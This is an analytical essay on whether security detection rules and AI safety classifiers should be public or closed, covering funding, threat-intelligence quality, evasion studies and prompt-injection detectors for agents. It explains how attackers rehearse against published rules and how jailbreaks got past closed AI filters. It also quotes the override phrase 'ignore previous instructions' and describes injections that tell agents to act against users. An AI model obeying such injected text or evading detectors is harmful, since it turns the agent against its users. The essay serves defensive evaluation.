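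Nine years later, VirusTotal (2025) reaffirmed the policy and offered contributors a free data feed and discounts that depend on how much they contribute. Individual researchers could scan files for free, and small teams could buy limited access from $5,000 a year. VirusTotal excluded security vendors that contribute no detections from every tier.

Contributors don't have to publish their signatures or models, only their verdicts. The arrangement can therefore include companies that would never release a rule.

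| Source | Who bears the cost | What others get for free |
|---|---|---|
| Snort | Subscribers and buyers of Cisco's security products | Most rules after 30 days, and the community rules at once |
| Emerging Threats | ET Pro customers | ET Open |
| ClamAV | Mostly Cisco | All official signatures at once |
| Sigma | Volunteers, through their time | All the rules at once |
| VirusTotal | Contributing vendors and paying customers | Scans for individuals, but no antivirus results for non-contributing vendors |

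### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Charging for detection raises money, but it leads to good products only if buyers can recognise them. Otherwise, good products may leave the market, as in the economist George Akerlof's example of second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average quality falls.

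Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, found signs of this problem in the market for threat intelligence, where vendors sell reports on hacking groups together with indicators of their activity. Because the licences forbid customers to show the data to researchers, one team member took an internship at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors and analysed the data there. The data contained 420,173 indicators published between 2013 and 2018.

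Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups. The vendors named the groups differently, so the researchers matched the names using a free list kept by Florian Roth, one of Sigma's creators. On average, the vendors' indicators for a group overlapped by 2.8% for internet addresses, 4.0% for domain names and 2.5% for file hashes. The highest overlap for any group was 21%.

These figures put a limit on how much the vendors could have been seeing. Suppose a group uses 100 domains, and the two feeds together list all of them without mistakes, with four domains in both. The feeds then contain 104 entries in total, an average of 52 each. Even in this best case, the average feed misses nearly half of the group's domains. The real feeds probably missed much more.

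When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second did so more than a month after the first, on average. This average is based on only 44 indicators because so few appeared in both feeds.

Bouwman and colleagues then compared the paid feeds with four free ones. Fewer than 1% of the paid indicators appeared in any of the free feeds, even though the researchers had chosen free sources that others often reuse. Customers were therefore getting data they couldn't download for free, but the comparison can't show whether that data was better.

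A large volunteer effort doesn't necessarily fill the gaps either. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a free sharing community with more than 4,000 members. The coalition mostly gathered information the security industry already had.

Leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year for threat intelligence. One customer negotiated a price down to a tenth of the original quote, which suggests the price had little to do with the cost of the product. For the 2020 study, the researchers also interviewed 14 professionals whose organisations bought such services, and only three mentioned price. Most judged quality by experience and instinct. They liked small, selective feeds because these wasted less of their analysts' time, and they worried much less about what a small feed might leave out.

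Customers' preference for fewer false alarms is understandable, because an analyst has to deal with every one but may never learn of a missed attack. However, it means a vendor can please its customers by flagging less, even if it catches no more attackers.

After an advanced group targeted one bank in the study, the bank asked four vendors what they knew about the group and compared their answers with its own observations. Two vendors were right, one was plainly wrong, and one knew nothing. The bank repeated the exercise a few times before choosing the two that had been right. Few buyers have both the evidence and the staff to do this, and Bouwman and colleagues suggest that vendors themselves may not know how well they track a particular group.

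Closed safety classifiers are easier to test than threat intelligence because a customer can run one on its own session logs and on staged attacks. Once the classifier is in use, though, customers are in much the same position as the people in the interviews. They notice when it blocks legitimate work but usually not when it misses an attack. Commercial pressure will probably reduce wrongful blocks more than missed attacks, unless someone outside the company finds and publicises the misses, as happened with Fable 5.

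### Agent Threat Rules' finances

ATR publishes its rules under the MIT licence and promises to do so permanently, which rules out a delay like Snort's. In the May 2026 appeal on Manifund, Lin, who had been living on savings, asked for $30,000 to $50,000 to work on the project full-time for six months. The money would also pay for an independent security audit and help the project expand to more than 800 rules and recruit one or two more maintainers. The higher figure is half the price of the cheapest leading threat intelligence subscription that Bouwman and colleagues found.

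ATR also opened an account on Open Collective, a site where projects raise money and publish what they spend. In June 2026, the balance was $0.00. The Agent Threat Rules page described the project as "one maintainer's nights and weekends" and set three targets:

| Monthly income | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | Servers, distribution and a minimal allowance for Lin |
| $8,000 | A second maintainer |
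| $25,000 | Quarterly research releases, public tests and conference talks |

According to the page, companies considering sponsorship see the dependence on one person as the biggest risk. A second maintainer would make each of them safer, but each would benefit more if another company paid for one.

The same page names Microsoft and Cisco as users of the rules. A second maintainer would cost $96,000 a year, which either company could easily afford. But both would still receive the rules if they paid nothing, like the firms in the $1,000 example. The empty account is only weak evidence that they will never pay, because ATR had announced the account less than six weeks earlier and large companies take time to approve sponsorships.

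Microsoft and Cisco also contribute in return. Test inputs from Microsoft's coding agent led to two new ATR rules, and Cisco gives away Skill Scanner and Quarry. These contributions are useful, but they don't provide Lin with an income.

ATR's most promising source of income may be the contracts it offers to large organisations, at about $20,000 to $200,000 or more a year. Customers would get a named contact, a response within 24 hours to newly disclosed vulnerabilities, and help running the rules on systems cut off from the internet. Like Snort's subscribers, they would pay for speed, but ATR's rules would remain free for everyone else. A large customer might still influence which vulnerabilities Lin deals with first.

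### Whether AI makes rules cheaper

If a rule cost $40 to write instead of $1,000, every firm in the invented example would gain by writing its own, so free-riding could no longer prevent the rule from existing. Sharing would still save money, since 100 firms working separately would spend $4,000 on a rule that one firm could write for $40. AI models have already made drafting this cheap, but making sure that the draft works is harder.

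*RulePilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a description of an attack into a query for Splunk, the log product. The agent plans the rule in steps, outlines it in a simplified notation, converts the outline into a query, runs the query on real logs and revises it if the results look wrong. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a rule cost about six cents and took 78 seconds. Asking the same model directly cost about one cent and took 12 seconds.

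The researchers tested the rules on 229,968 log entries from 61 simulated attacks. RulePilot's rules found every malicious entry without a false alarm in four of the 13 attack stages, including initial access and data collection. They did worst on privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains more control over a computer. They found 21% of the malicious entries at that stage, and 60% of the entries they flagged were malicious. GPT-4o on its own detected nothing at that stage. Many failures came from descriptions that didn't explicitly state the behaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues conclude that a person still has to check each rule before anyone uses it. The six-cent cost doesn't include that person's time.

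*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a task closer to an analyst's whole job. The agent gets a short description of what to detect, a library of 37 threat reports, and logs that mix a staged attack with ordinary activity. It has to find the relevant report, identify which of 12 log sources matter, test queries, and submit a Sigma rule and a working query. The Microsoft team ran 16 model configurations on 50 of these tasks. Scores range from 0 to 1, with 65% based on the quality of the detection and the rest on the intermediate steps.

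Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.637. It earned about 57% of the available marks for detection quality alone. The average across all the models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers, 0.517 for attacks on a system that manages software containers, and 0.282 for cloud attacks, which involved several steps recorded in different logs. Later models are considerably more capable, so these scores are more useful for seeing which rules are hard to write than for judging the limits of current AI.

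The test also starts after somebody has discovered the attack and described it. When Chakraborty and colleagues withheld the threat reports from five models, total scores fell by 0.08 to 0.15. Much of that drop was automatic, because the models could no longer earn marks for finding the right report. Detection quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. The models could manage without the full report because the task already specified what behaviour to look for. For a new attack, a researcher or another AI system has to work that out first, which may cost far more than writing the rule.

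AutoSigma, the system described in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, is designed to automate more of this work. It takes a threat report, fills in missing details from MITRE ATT&CK and a public vulnerability database, and breaks the attack into individual steps. For each step, it uses the most similar existing Sigma rule as a template. One language model then writes a new rule and another critiques it until the rule passes. In tests on security blogs and reports about three state-linked hacking groups, AutoSigma outperformed rival systems on rule validity and relevance, and covered more attack techniques.

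AutoSigma and Sigma-Hunter both depend on rules that people have already shared, so the low cost of AI-written rules is partly due to years of volunteer work. Volunteers could also get less credit, because a model that learned from hundreds of contributors will not usually name any of them in the rules it writes. But a volunteer who uses such a model can write more rules in an evening.

Checking the draft rules remains the bottleneck. Sigma-Hunter's developers found that several general-purpose models wrote correctly formatted rules with weak detection logic, so passing an automatic syntax check is weak evidence that a rule is any good. They expect an analyst to compare each draft with the organisation's own logs, run it on past data and adjust the exceptions before using it. If that takes an hour of a specialist's time, it costs much more than producing the draft, but still far less than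 $1,000.

A shared ruleset can reduce the testing each user has to do, because one careful test of the general logic helps every user. Someone still has to do that testing, though, and faster drafting gives them more rules to test.

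## What attackers gain from reading the rules

Attackers can test a shared rule as easily as defenders can. Someone planning an intrusion can download SigmaHQ's rules, rehearse the attack on a private machine where the eventual victim can't see it, and adjust it until no rule fires.

Publishing a rule also lets more defenders use and correct it, so the dispute is whether publication helps attackers avoid the rule more than it helps defenders improve it. The fair comparison is with the same rule kept private. A company that would otherwise have no rule is better off even with one that every serious attacker has read.

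### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled a similar question in favour of openness. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys and everything else should count as public knowledge. A key is a secret value, usually a long random number, that determines how the cipher scrambles a message.

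*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a design. People can use different keys in different places and change them often, so losing one does limited damage. And if a key is random, anyone can calculate how hard it is to guess. A random 128-bit key takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses on average.

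The secret in a detection rule is its content, not a separate key, because anyone who knows what the rule looks for also knows what to avoid. If a private rule leaks, its author can't replace it as easily as a cryptographic key, since there may be only a few good ways to describe the attack. Nobody can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess a rule, either. An experienced intruder who hasn't seen Verhoef's example probably still suspects that some defenders watch for `chattr -i`.

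The CITP post gives a military example of the same problem. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to keep the ship's route secret. A detection rule is more like the route than like a cipher, because knowing it helps an attacker avoid detection.

Organisations keep some choices private, such as which rules they switch on and what exceptions they add, and these choices work a little like a secret key. But an attacker doesn't need to guess which public rules a target uses if one version of the attack avoids every public rule.

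Petitcolas also draws the wider lesson that any secret in a security system is a potential weakness, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. A private collection of thousands of rules does badly by that standard. This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it isn't a reason to publish the rules. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy has the design, but they can still try to keep it secret.

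### Anderson's symmetry argument

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under certain assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He was writing about software bugs. For a detection rule, the equivalent of a bug is a version of the attack that the rule misses.

The argument starts with the way testing improves a program. Testers find the most obvious bugs early and the rare ones much later. Anderson takes the chance that a particular bug is still undetected after testing for a time t to be e^(−Et), where E is larger for more obvious bugs. Adding up the bugs that remain in a large system after long testing gives a simple result:

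```
failure rate ≈ K / t
```

K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing makes the system about ten times as reliable.

Now suppose the owner closes the system, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers need λ times as long, which on its own would cut the failure rate to K/λt. But closing the system has also slowed the testers. Their t hours of work removed only the bugs that t/λ hours would have removed from an open system, so t/λ has to replace t in the formula:

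```
failure rate ≈ K / (λ × t/λ) = K / t
```

With λ = 5, testers who spend 10,000 hours on the closed system get only as far as they would in 2,000 hours on an open one. The system they leave would fail five times as often if attackers could work as fast as they do on an open system, but attackers are also slowed by a factor of five, so the failure rate is the same as before.

Some readers took this as a claim that open systems are never better than closed ones. In a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson replied that the theorem is useful because it shows which conditions to check. The theorem requires that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and follow the same statistical pattern, that people discover them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as it is found.

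Gaps in detection rules are hard to fix promptly. An attacker who finds a gap will use it quietly rather than report it, and even the flaws that defenders report can go unfixed for a long time. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame.

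The number of gaps also matters. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of them, and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker uses.

Anderson argues that such a system favours attackers, but it also breaks the symmetry between open and closed systems, because secrecy helps defenders more than openness does. Closing the system barely hurts the defenders, whose search was achieving very little, but it raises the time the attacker needs from 1,000 hours to 5,000 (if λ is again 5). The case for publishing a rule to improve it therefore depends partly on whether readers can find most of its gaps or only a tiny fraction.

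### Swire's conditions for hiding a defence

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, wanted to reconcile the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime poster's warning that "loose lips sink ships". An early draft of his argument, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may stop the first intruder, but anyone who has seen it will walk round it next time and can tell others where it is.

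Hiding a defence works best when attackers are facing it for the first time, learn little from each attempt and can't pass on what they learn. Attacks on computer networks often don't meet these conditions, because each attempt takes little effort and attackers can share their results immediately. A defender can regain some of the advantage of secrecy by replacing old hidden defences with new ones.

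A hidden camera is different, because an intruder can walk past it many times without learning that it is there. Swire grouped intrusion detection with cameras and wiretaps. The draft concludes that, on security grounds alone, openness may suit firewalls and packaged software but not this kind of surveillance. There might be other reasons for openness, such as checking that the people doing the monitoring obey the law.

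The finished article appeared in 2004 and gives more weight to what defenders gain. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, it sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

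An army can restrict its secrets to people it has identified and can order them to adopt a better defence. Disclosure helps more when there are many independent users and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or make them act.

In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) objected that defenders can't easily estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that they will make bad decisions if they underestimate it. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard to make, but thought surveillance was the one clear case for secrecy.

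### A public Sigma rule and a closed classifier

When a private Sigma rule only raises alerts, they appear on an analyst's screen, and the intruder doesn't learn which command set one off, or whether any did. If the rule is public, attackers can test as many commands as they like on their own systems, see whether each one triggers an alert, and share a version that doesn't. A language model can also learn public rules, as Sigma-Hunter did, so an AI agent may have learned them before it starts a task.

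But Sigma also has many users with no common chain of command, and SigmaHQ can't share its rules with all of them without also sharing them with attackers. That puts the rules in the information-sharing cell of Swire's table, where publication helps both sides a lot and whether to publish depends on which side it helps more.

When a closed classifier blocks requests, an attacker can learn which versions of a request work by seeing which are refused and which are answered. People can also share successful jailbreaks. By Swire's conditions, secrecy should therefore protect a blocking classifier less well than a silent alert.

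Keeping a classifier secret still has some value, because the attacker has to make the attempts on the vendor's servers. In a 2004 mailing-list post, *Re: Security & Obscurity*, the security researcher Dave Aitel argued that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't true of a program on somebody else's system to which the attacker has only occasional access. Aitel's point holds for a downloaded Sigma rule. Anthropic's classifiers fall between the two cases, since anyone can query them, but only through an account, and some blocked requests cost money. The vendor can also follow Swire's advice to dig new pits by studying the attempts and retraining the classifier.

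Google's threat detection service reports threats to the customer instead of blocking them, so an outsider who attacks a customer's agent can't directly see whether the attack was detected. However, the attacker may be able to buy the same service and test attacks on their own agent.

Current practice is almost the reverse of what Swire's conditions would suggest. Vendors hide classifiers whose verdicts attackers can see, while Sigma's volunteers publish rules for silent alerts, where secrecy would work best. The volunteers publish them because far more defenders can use a public rule than a private one.

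### How often researchers could avoid Sigma rules

Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, measured how often an attacker who has read a Sigma rule can avoid it. They tested the 292 rules for detecting suspicious program launches on Windows that were in SigmaHQ's repository on 4 February 2021. This was the largest group of rules, at 41% of the total, and testing it required no proprietary system except Windows.

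For each rule, the researchers read the text and any linked reports, carried out the suspicious action on a Windows 10 machine, and checked that the rule fired. They then looked for another command that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any other Sigma rule. They assumed that an attacker who can start a program can also choose the options it starts with.

| Result | Rules | Share |
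|---|---|---|
| Fully evadable | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evadable | 19 | 7% |
| Possibly evadable, but not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Broken | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

A rule is "partly evadable" if it describes several versions of an attack and the researchers could evade it with at least one of them, but not all. Every successful evasion needed only small changes to the command.

These results don't show that openness caused Sigma's weakness, because Uetz and colleagues didn't test a private ruleset or attackers who couldn't see the rules. The researchers regard evasion as a problem with any rule that describes known attacks. An intruder may also evade a rule by accident, by typing a command in a way the rule's author didn't expect, and keeping the rule private would not prevent that.

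A fair test would give the same people equal time to evade two rulesets of similar quality, only one of which they could read. Anderson wanted a similar study in 2002, of a program that had split into open and closed versions.

One of the study's conclusions supports secrecy. Uetz and colleagues think it is practically impossible to rewrite the affected rules to catch every variation. If they are right, these rules are somewhat like Anderson's system of a million bugs, and readers who close one gap at a time will do little to stop a determined attacker.

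The 12 broken rules are evidence for publishing rules openly. They failed to detect the attacks they were written for even when the attacker made no effort to hide, and outsiders discovered this because they could read and run them. Volunteers had already fixed or removed some of the 12, and the researchers' reports led to fixes for four more. If a rule were in Cisco's protected format, a subscriber would have to notice that it never fired and then persuade Cisco to look.

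### AMIDES

Uetz and colleagues responded to the gaps by adding a second detector instead of rewriting the rules. A slightly altered command usually still closely resembles the original, so their open-source program, AMIDES (Adaptive Misuse Detection System), looks for events that are similar to the ones a rule describes but don't quite match it.

AMIDES is trained on the Sigma rules as examples of attacks and on the organisation's own past events as examples of harmless activity. This means nobody has to collect a large set of real attacks to train it. It classifies a new event by whether it is closer to the rules or to the harmless events. The ordinary rules keep running alongside it, so the organisation doesn't lose any existing detections. When AMIDES raises an alert, it also lists the rules the attacker probably avoided, which gives an analyst more information than a score alone.

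The researchers tested AMIDES on four weeks of events from a network with more than 50,000 users. The network belonged to a German government agency, according to Fraunhofer, the research organisation where most of the researchers worked. For the attacks, they used 512 evasions they had written while studying the rules. Harmless events in the test data outnumbered malicious ones by about 145,000 to one. At its default sensitivity, AMIDES caught about 70% of the evasions with no false alarms.

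This result is impressive because false alarms usually outnumber real detections when attacks are so rare. But false positive rates depend on the data, as SnortML's tests showed, so AMIDES may well raise some false alarms on another organisation's network.

The researchers had also written the 512 evasions to avoid the Sigma rules, before AMIDES existed. An attacker can download AMIDES too, and one who practised against it would presumably evade it more than 30% of the time.

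However, that attacker would not have the organisation's record of harmless events. Two organisations can run the same program with the same public rules and get somewhat different detectors because their events differ. The private events therefore work a little like a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, as a private policy might for Shieldstral. The key is weak because office networks are similar enough for an attacker to guess much of what normal activity looks like, but the events are harder to copy than a rule.

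### How well secrecy works

Makers of commercial network detectors usually keep their signatures private to prevent evasion and to stop attackers from deliberately setting off floods of false alerts. But *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* (Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues, 2005) found that outsiders could learn enough about private signatures to evade them, and concluded that secrecy doesn't necessarily make a system more resistant. *Improving Signature Testing Through Dynamic Data Flow Analysis* (Balzarotti, Robertson and colleagues) reports that testers had found blind spots in other closed network detectors too. People who could only send requests have also got past closed AI filters, including the ones on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

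These results show that secrecy isn't enough by itself. They provide far less evidence of how much secrecy slows attackers, which is what Anderson's λ measures. Anthropic's testers found only one serious weakness in its January 2026 classifiers, but that result reflects both the quality of the classifiers and the effect of hiding them. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to give some testers the weights and see how much faster they succeeded than the others.

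Obscurity can also protect a system for decades and then fail suddenly. Anderson describes the security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. For around 20 years few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention, and nobody used that time to find the flaws. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

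### How quickly rules change

Publishing a rule improves it only if somebody acts on what readers find. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced the histories of 4,204 Sigma rules and 2,655 rules from a public collection run by Splunk. They counted only changes to the tests that decide which events a rule matches, not edits to descriptions or formatting.

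About 56% of the rules in both the Sigma and Splunk collections had changed at least once by April 2026. Among those, the median time to the first change was 61 days for Sigma and 147 days for Splunk. About 30% of all Sigma rules changed within 90 days of release, so an attacker who finds a gap in a Sigma rule on the day it comes out has roughly a 70% chance that the rule's tests will still be the same three months later.

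Some rules stay the same because they work well, and others change in ways that don't make them harder to evade. Long and Evans used a language model, with human checks, to infer the purpose of each change. They found that roughly a quarter to a third of rules alternated between changes meant to catch more attacks and changes meant to reduce false alarms. Reducing false alarms usually means narrowing a rule, which can create a new gap in detection.

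Maintainers can fix a mistake quickly once they notice it. About 9% of the Sigma rules with changed tests went back to an earlier structure at least once, and 45% of these reversals came within a day. But maintainers' attention fades, and changes to Sigma's tests fell sharply after peaking around 2022, although the collection was still large.

Rules with fewer readers may change as much as widely read ones, or more. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied the network rules of a company that monitors hundreds of clients, using both rulesets it bought and private rules it wrote. Over 13 years, its staff never meaningfully updated 65% of the private rules. For the official Snort ruleset, which far more people can read, the figure was 97%, although the researchers had only about two years of records for it. In that time, Talos, which maintains the ruleset, made 355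 changes to what its nearly 13,000 rules look for.

The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the private rules plausibly changed more because the company's rule writers worked with the analysts who handled the alerts and heard about bad rules directly. This feedback may improve a rule more than having many potential readers would. It also tends to make rules narrower. In a sample of 50 updates to the private rules, 36% made a rule more specific and 10% made it more general.

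A public edit that closes a gap in a detection rule also shows attackers where the gap was, and they can try to exploit it at organisations that still use the old version. When Anthropic retrains a classifier on its own servers, there is no old version left for attackers to find and no public record of what changed.

### What a 30-day delay does

Snort's registered users get most new rules 30 days after subscribers do. The delay does little to keep the rules from a serious attacker, who can buy a cheap personal subscription.

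Attackers who don't subscribe can't read a new rule for a month, which is about 4% of its life if it stays in use for two years. Since Talos rarely changes what a rule looks for, the version they can read on day 31 will usually be the one subscribers are still running. The delay would protect subscribers better if Talos spent the month testing each rule against likely variations of the attack and gave subscribers the next version just as the old one became public.

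The month's delay can harm registered users, as the Citrix attacks showed. A delay also postpones corrections from outside readers. If SigmaHQ delayed its rules by a month, and outside readers prompt most of its changes, the first change to a rule might typically come about three months after its release instead of two.

A month of secrecy helps more when a rule names the internet address used in one current campaign, because the attackers could change the address as soon as they read the rule, and the campaign may end within the month. But other potential victims need the rule during that month, so limited sharing through a system such as MISP makes more sense than making everyone outside the paying group wait.

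A rule for an unfixed flaw is different because it may help a reader work out what the flaw is. Swire's interviews with security experts in 2001 suggested that knowledge of a new attack often spread slowly, which gave a software maker time to prepare a fix before announcing the problem. Many attackers then were following scripts they didn't understand and gave up if a step failed. AI models can now help such attackers past the failed step, so software makers probably have less time. Delaying these rules until a fix is ready is easier to justify than always delaying them for 30 days.

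## What each detector catches and who can verify it

Even when nobody is trying to evade a detection rule, it can miss attacks that its author never thought of. Lin publishes unusually frank figures on how often this happens to ATR. The project's README, which Socket's catalogue reproduces, gives results for 18 test sets from 23 May 2026, including these:

| Test set | Cases | What the cases are | Recall |
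|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 4,957 | People's attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot | 99.1% |
| garak, in the wild | 650 | Jailbreaks that people have used on real models | 98.0% |
| hackaprompt | 4,780 | Entries from a contest in hijacking language models | 66.0% |
| PINT | 850 | Prompt injections, with some harmless text | 63.2% |
| garak, all families | 3,475 | 23 kinds of attack, some in disguised text | 38.5% |
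| JailbreakBench | 100 | Plainly harmful requests | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Plainly harmful requests | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Plainly harmful requests | 1.3% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | Reworded adversarial prompts | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | Reworded adversarial prompts | 0.0% |

ATR ran these tests itself. The test sets contain prompts and conversations but no tool calls, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would work on an agent's session log.

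### Reading ATR's results

Garak is a free tool from the chip maker NVIDIA that probes language models for weaknesses. ATR's rules caught 637 of the 650 jailbreaks in Garak's "in the wild" set, and the project advertises this 98.0% result. The rules do noticeably worse on the wider set, which includes attacks that disguise text with unusual characters or encodings. ATR's patterns deliberately don't cover these attacks. To Lin's credit, the README gives both figures and explains the difference.

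The three sets of plainly harmful requests test whether a detector catches misuse rather than prompt injection. The README's example is a request to explain how to make a bomb. A user who asks that isn't trying to hijack an agent or override its instructions, and stopping the request is a job for the model's safety training or a misuse classifier like Anthropic's. ATR flagged about 22 of the 1,020 requests, which is a poor result for a misuse filter but a weak criticism of rules for detecting prompt injection.

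The HH-RLHF result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Anthropic collected that set by paying people to try to get harmful answers out of a model, and much of it is also in ordinary language. Yet ATR reports 99.1% recall on it. Some of the rules may have come from this set, since the README mentions attacks "not present in the training corpus". If so, the score mainly shows that the rules match text their author had already seen.

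ATR's worst results for its main purpose are on PromptBench and PromptInject, which the README describes as academic collections of adversarial paraphrases. The rules flagged none of the 4,360 cases.

The README also reports 100% precision on almost every set, which means very little. Every alert is correct in a set that contains only attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. The README states that such sets have no false positive rate and records a zero for them.

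ATR's precision on PINT is 99.7%, which implies at least one false alarm, so PINT must contain some harmless text. One false alarm among at most 850 cases is a false positive rate of at least 0.1%, but the README lists 0.0%, a small error that readers can find with simple arithmetic.

### Why rules pass their own tests and still miss attacks

The README's sample rule passes its test because the test attack contains the phrase the rule matches, "ignore previous instructions". The rule misses the same instruction in different words, and adding more tests with the same phrase wouldn't reveal this.

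Writing more rules doesn't solve it either, because each rule covers only the wordings its author has collected, and there are far more ways to phrase an order than anyone can list. According to ATR's website, the patterns also miss attacks in other languages.

*AgentTrust* (2026) divides threats to agents into those that a rule can decide and those that no rule can, which need a model as judge. It tries to prove this division by making the strongest case it can for rules. A rule can easily identify an outgoing request to a known malicious address, for example, but deciding whether an email contains instructions for an agent to act against its user usually requires understanding the email.

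*AgentTrust* notes, though, that classifiers also perform worse on text unlike their training data and can fail under simple evasions.

### How classifiers perform on agents' tasks

Researchers usually test safety classifiers on harmful text, and good results there may not carry over to agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's open-weight classifier. The classifier flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, which plants prompt injections in simulated tasks for tool-using agents, it flagged only 54% and wrongly blocked 10%.

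The paper's explanation is that categories of harmful content apply only partly to an agent's actions. An injection that tells a banking agent to pay a stranger need not contain anything violent, hateful or otherwise offensive. Llama Guard was trained to recognise offensive content, so there is little in such an injection for it to detect.

The paper also used general language models as judges, and their performance depended heavily on the setting. It measured each judge by the chance that it would score a random attack higher than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One small model got 0.84 on office tasks and 0.44 on tasks in Slack, the workplace chat program. These figures are rough, because the Slack test had only five injections and the four AgentDojo settings had 35 in total.

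*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared 15 guard models on a single benchmark, including one made by the paper's own team. On English prompt injections, NVIDIA's Nemotron safety guard had 85% recall, Llama Guard 3 had 71%, and the newer and larger Llama Guard 4 had 66%. The Nemotron model typically took about 243 milliseconds per case and Llama Guard 3 about 63. These delays add up when an agent makes a hundred tool calls.

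We can learn almost nothing about how rules compare with Llama Guard by setting these figures beside ATR's 63.2% on PINT, because the test sets are different. Even within one benchmark, a model may have trained on some of the test cases. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* marks the scores affected by this overlap, which is at least 27.1% for its Russian prompt injections.

Two other studies compare closed and open models. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested whether models could detect prompt injections against web-browsing agents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a closed general-purpose model, did best among the commercial services, with 90.45% accuracy on attacks that use pop-ups. On the same attacks, the vision version of Llama Guard 3 had 4% recall and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had 2%.

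Being closed doesn't explain GPT-4.1's success, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are also closed and missed many attacks in the study's main test. GPT-4.1 is a general model that the researchers used as a judge, while Prompt Guard 2 has only 86 million parameters, so a company choosing between them would face very different costs. The researchers' own guard model beat both the closed and the open models on another set of attacks.

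*GuardrailAgent* (2026) included a closed product that OpenAI offers specifically for classifying harmful content. On harmless prompts, the false positive rates were:

| Detector | Access | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Open-weight | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard | Open-weight | 0.6% |
| GuardrailAgent | The researchers' own system | 1.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Closed | 2.2% |

A detector can achieve a low rate by flagging very little, so the rate has to be read alongside recall. The paper combines recall and precision into an F1 score, which is low if either is low. GuardrailAgent scored 0.958, and none of the other systems reached 0.835. This test used jailbreaks rather than agents' session logs, and the researchers' system again scored highest on their own test.

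The choice of test can also make a detector look far better than it is. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, on difficult cases that included harmless prompts worded like attacks, as a security analyst's question about a suspicious email might be. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, LLM Guard caught 0.29% of the attacks, and at 1% it caught none.

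### The missing common test

No public test seems to have run written rules, open-weight classifiers and closed classifiers on the same agent session logs, so we don't know which of the three catches the most attacks for a given number of false alarms.

Plenty of logs are available for testing detectors. *ATBench* (2026) provides complete agent records, including the user's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. A detector must judge whether each record as a whole is safe or unsafe. For unsafe records, the benchmark also labels the type of risk along three dimensions.

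ATBench doesn't label individual steps. If an agent reads a password and sends it to a stranger at step 5, but a rule fires because of a harmless file at step 2, the benchmark would still count the rule as correct. This matters more for a Quarry rule, which is supposed to show an analyst the steps that triggered it, than for a classifier that gives one verdict on a whole log.

Other researchers have built their own benchmarks. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector for prompt injection, cites ATBench, TraceSafe, AgentDrift and GuardianAgentBench, all from 2026. TraceSafe tests guardrails on logs with several tool calls, while AgentDrift labels the steps of agents that an injection has hijacked. A vendor can therefore choose among several benchmarks, and two detectors with high scores may not have been tested on any of the same attacks.

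Rules and classifiers also need different inputs. An ATR rule checks one named field and Quarry checks an ordered log, whereas many classifiers read only a prompt and a reply. A fair test would have to convert each log into the format each detector reads, without removing evidence that the detector needs.

### When attacks are rare

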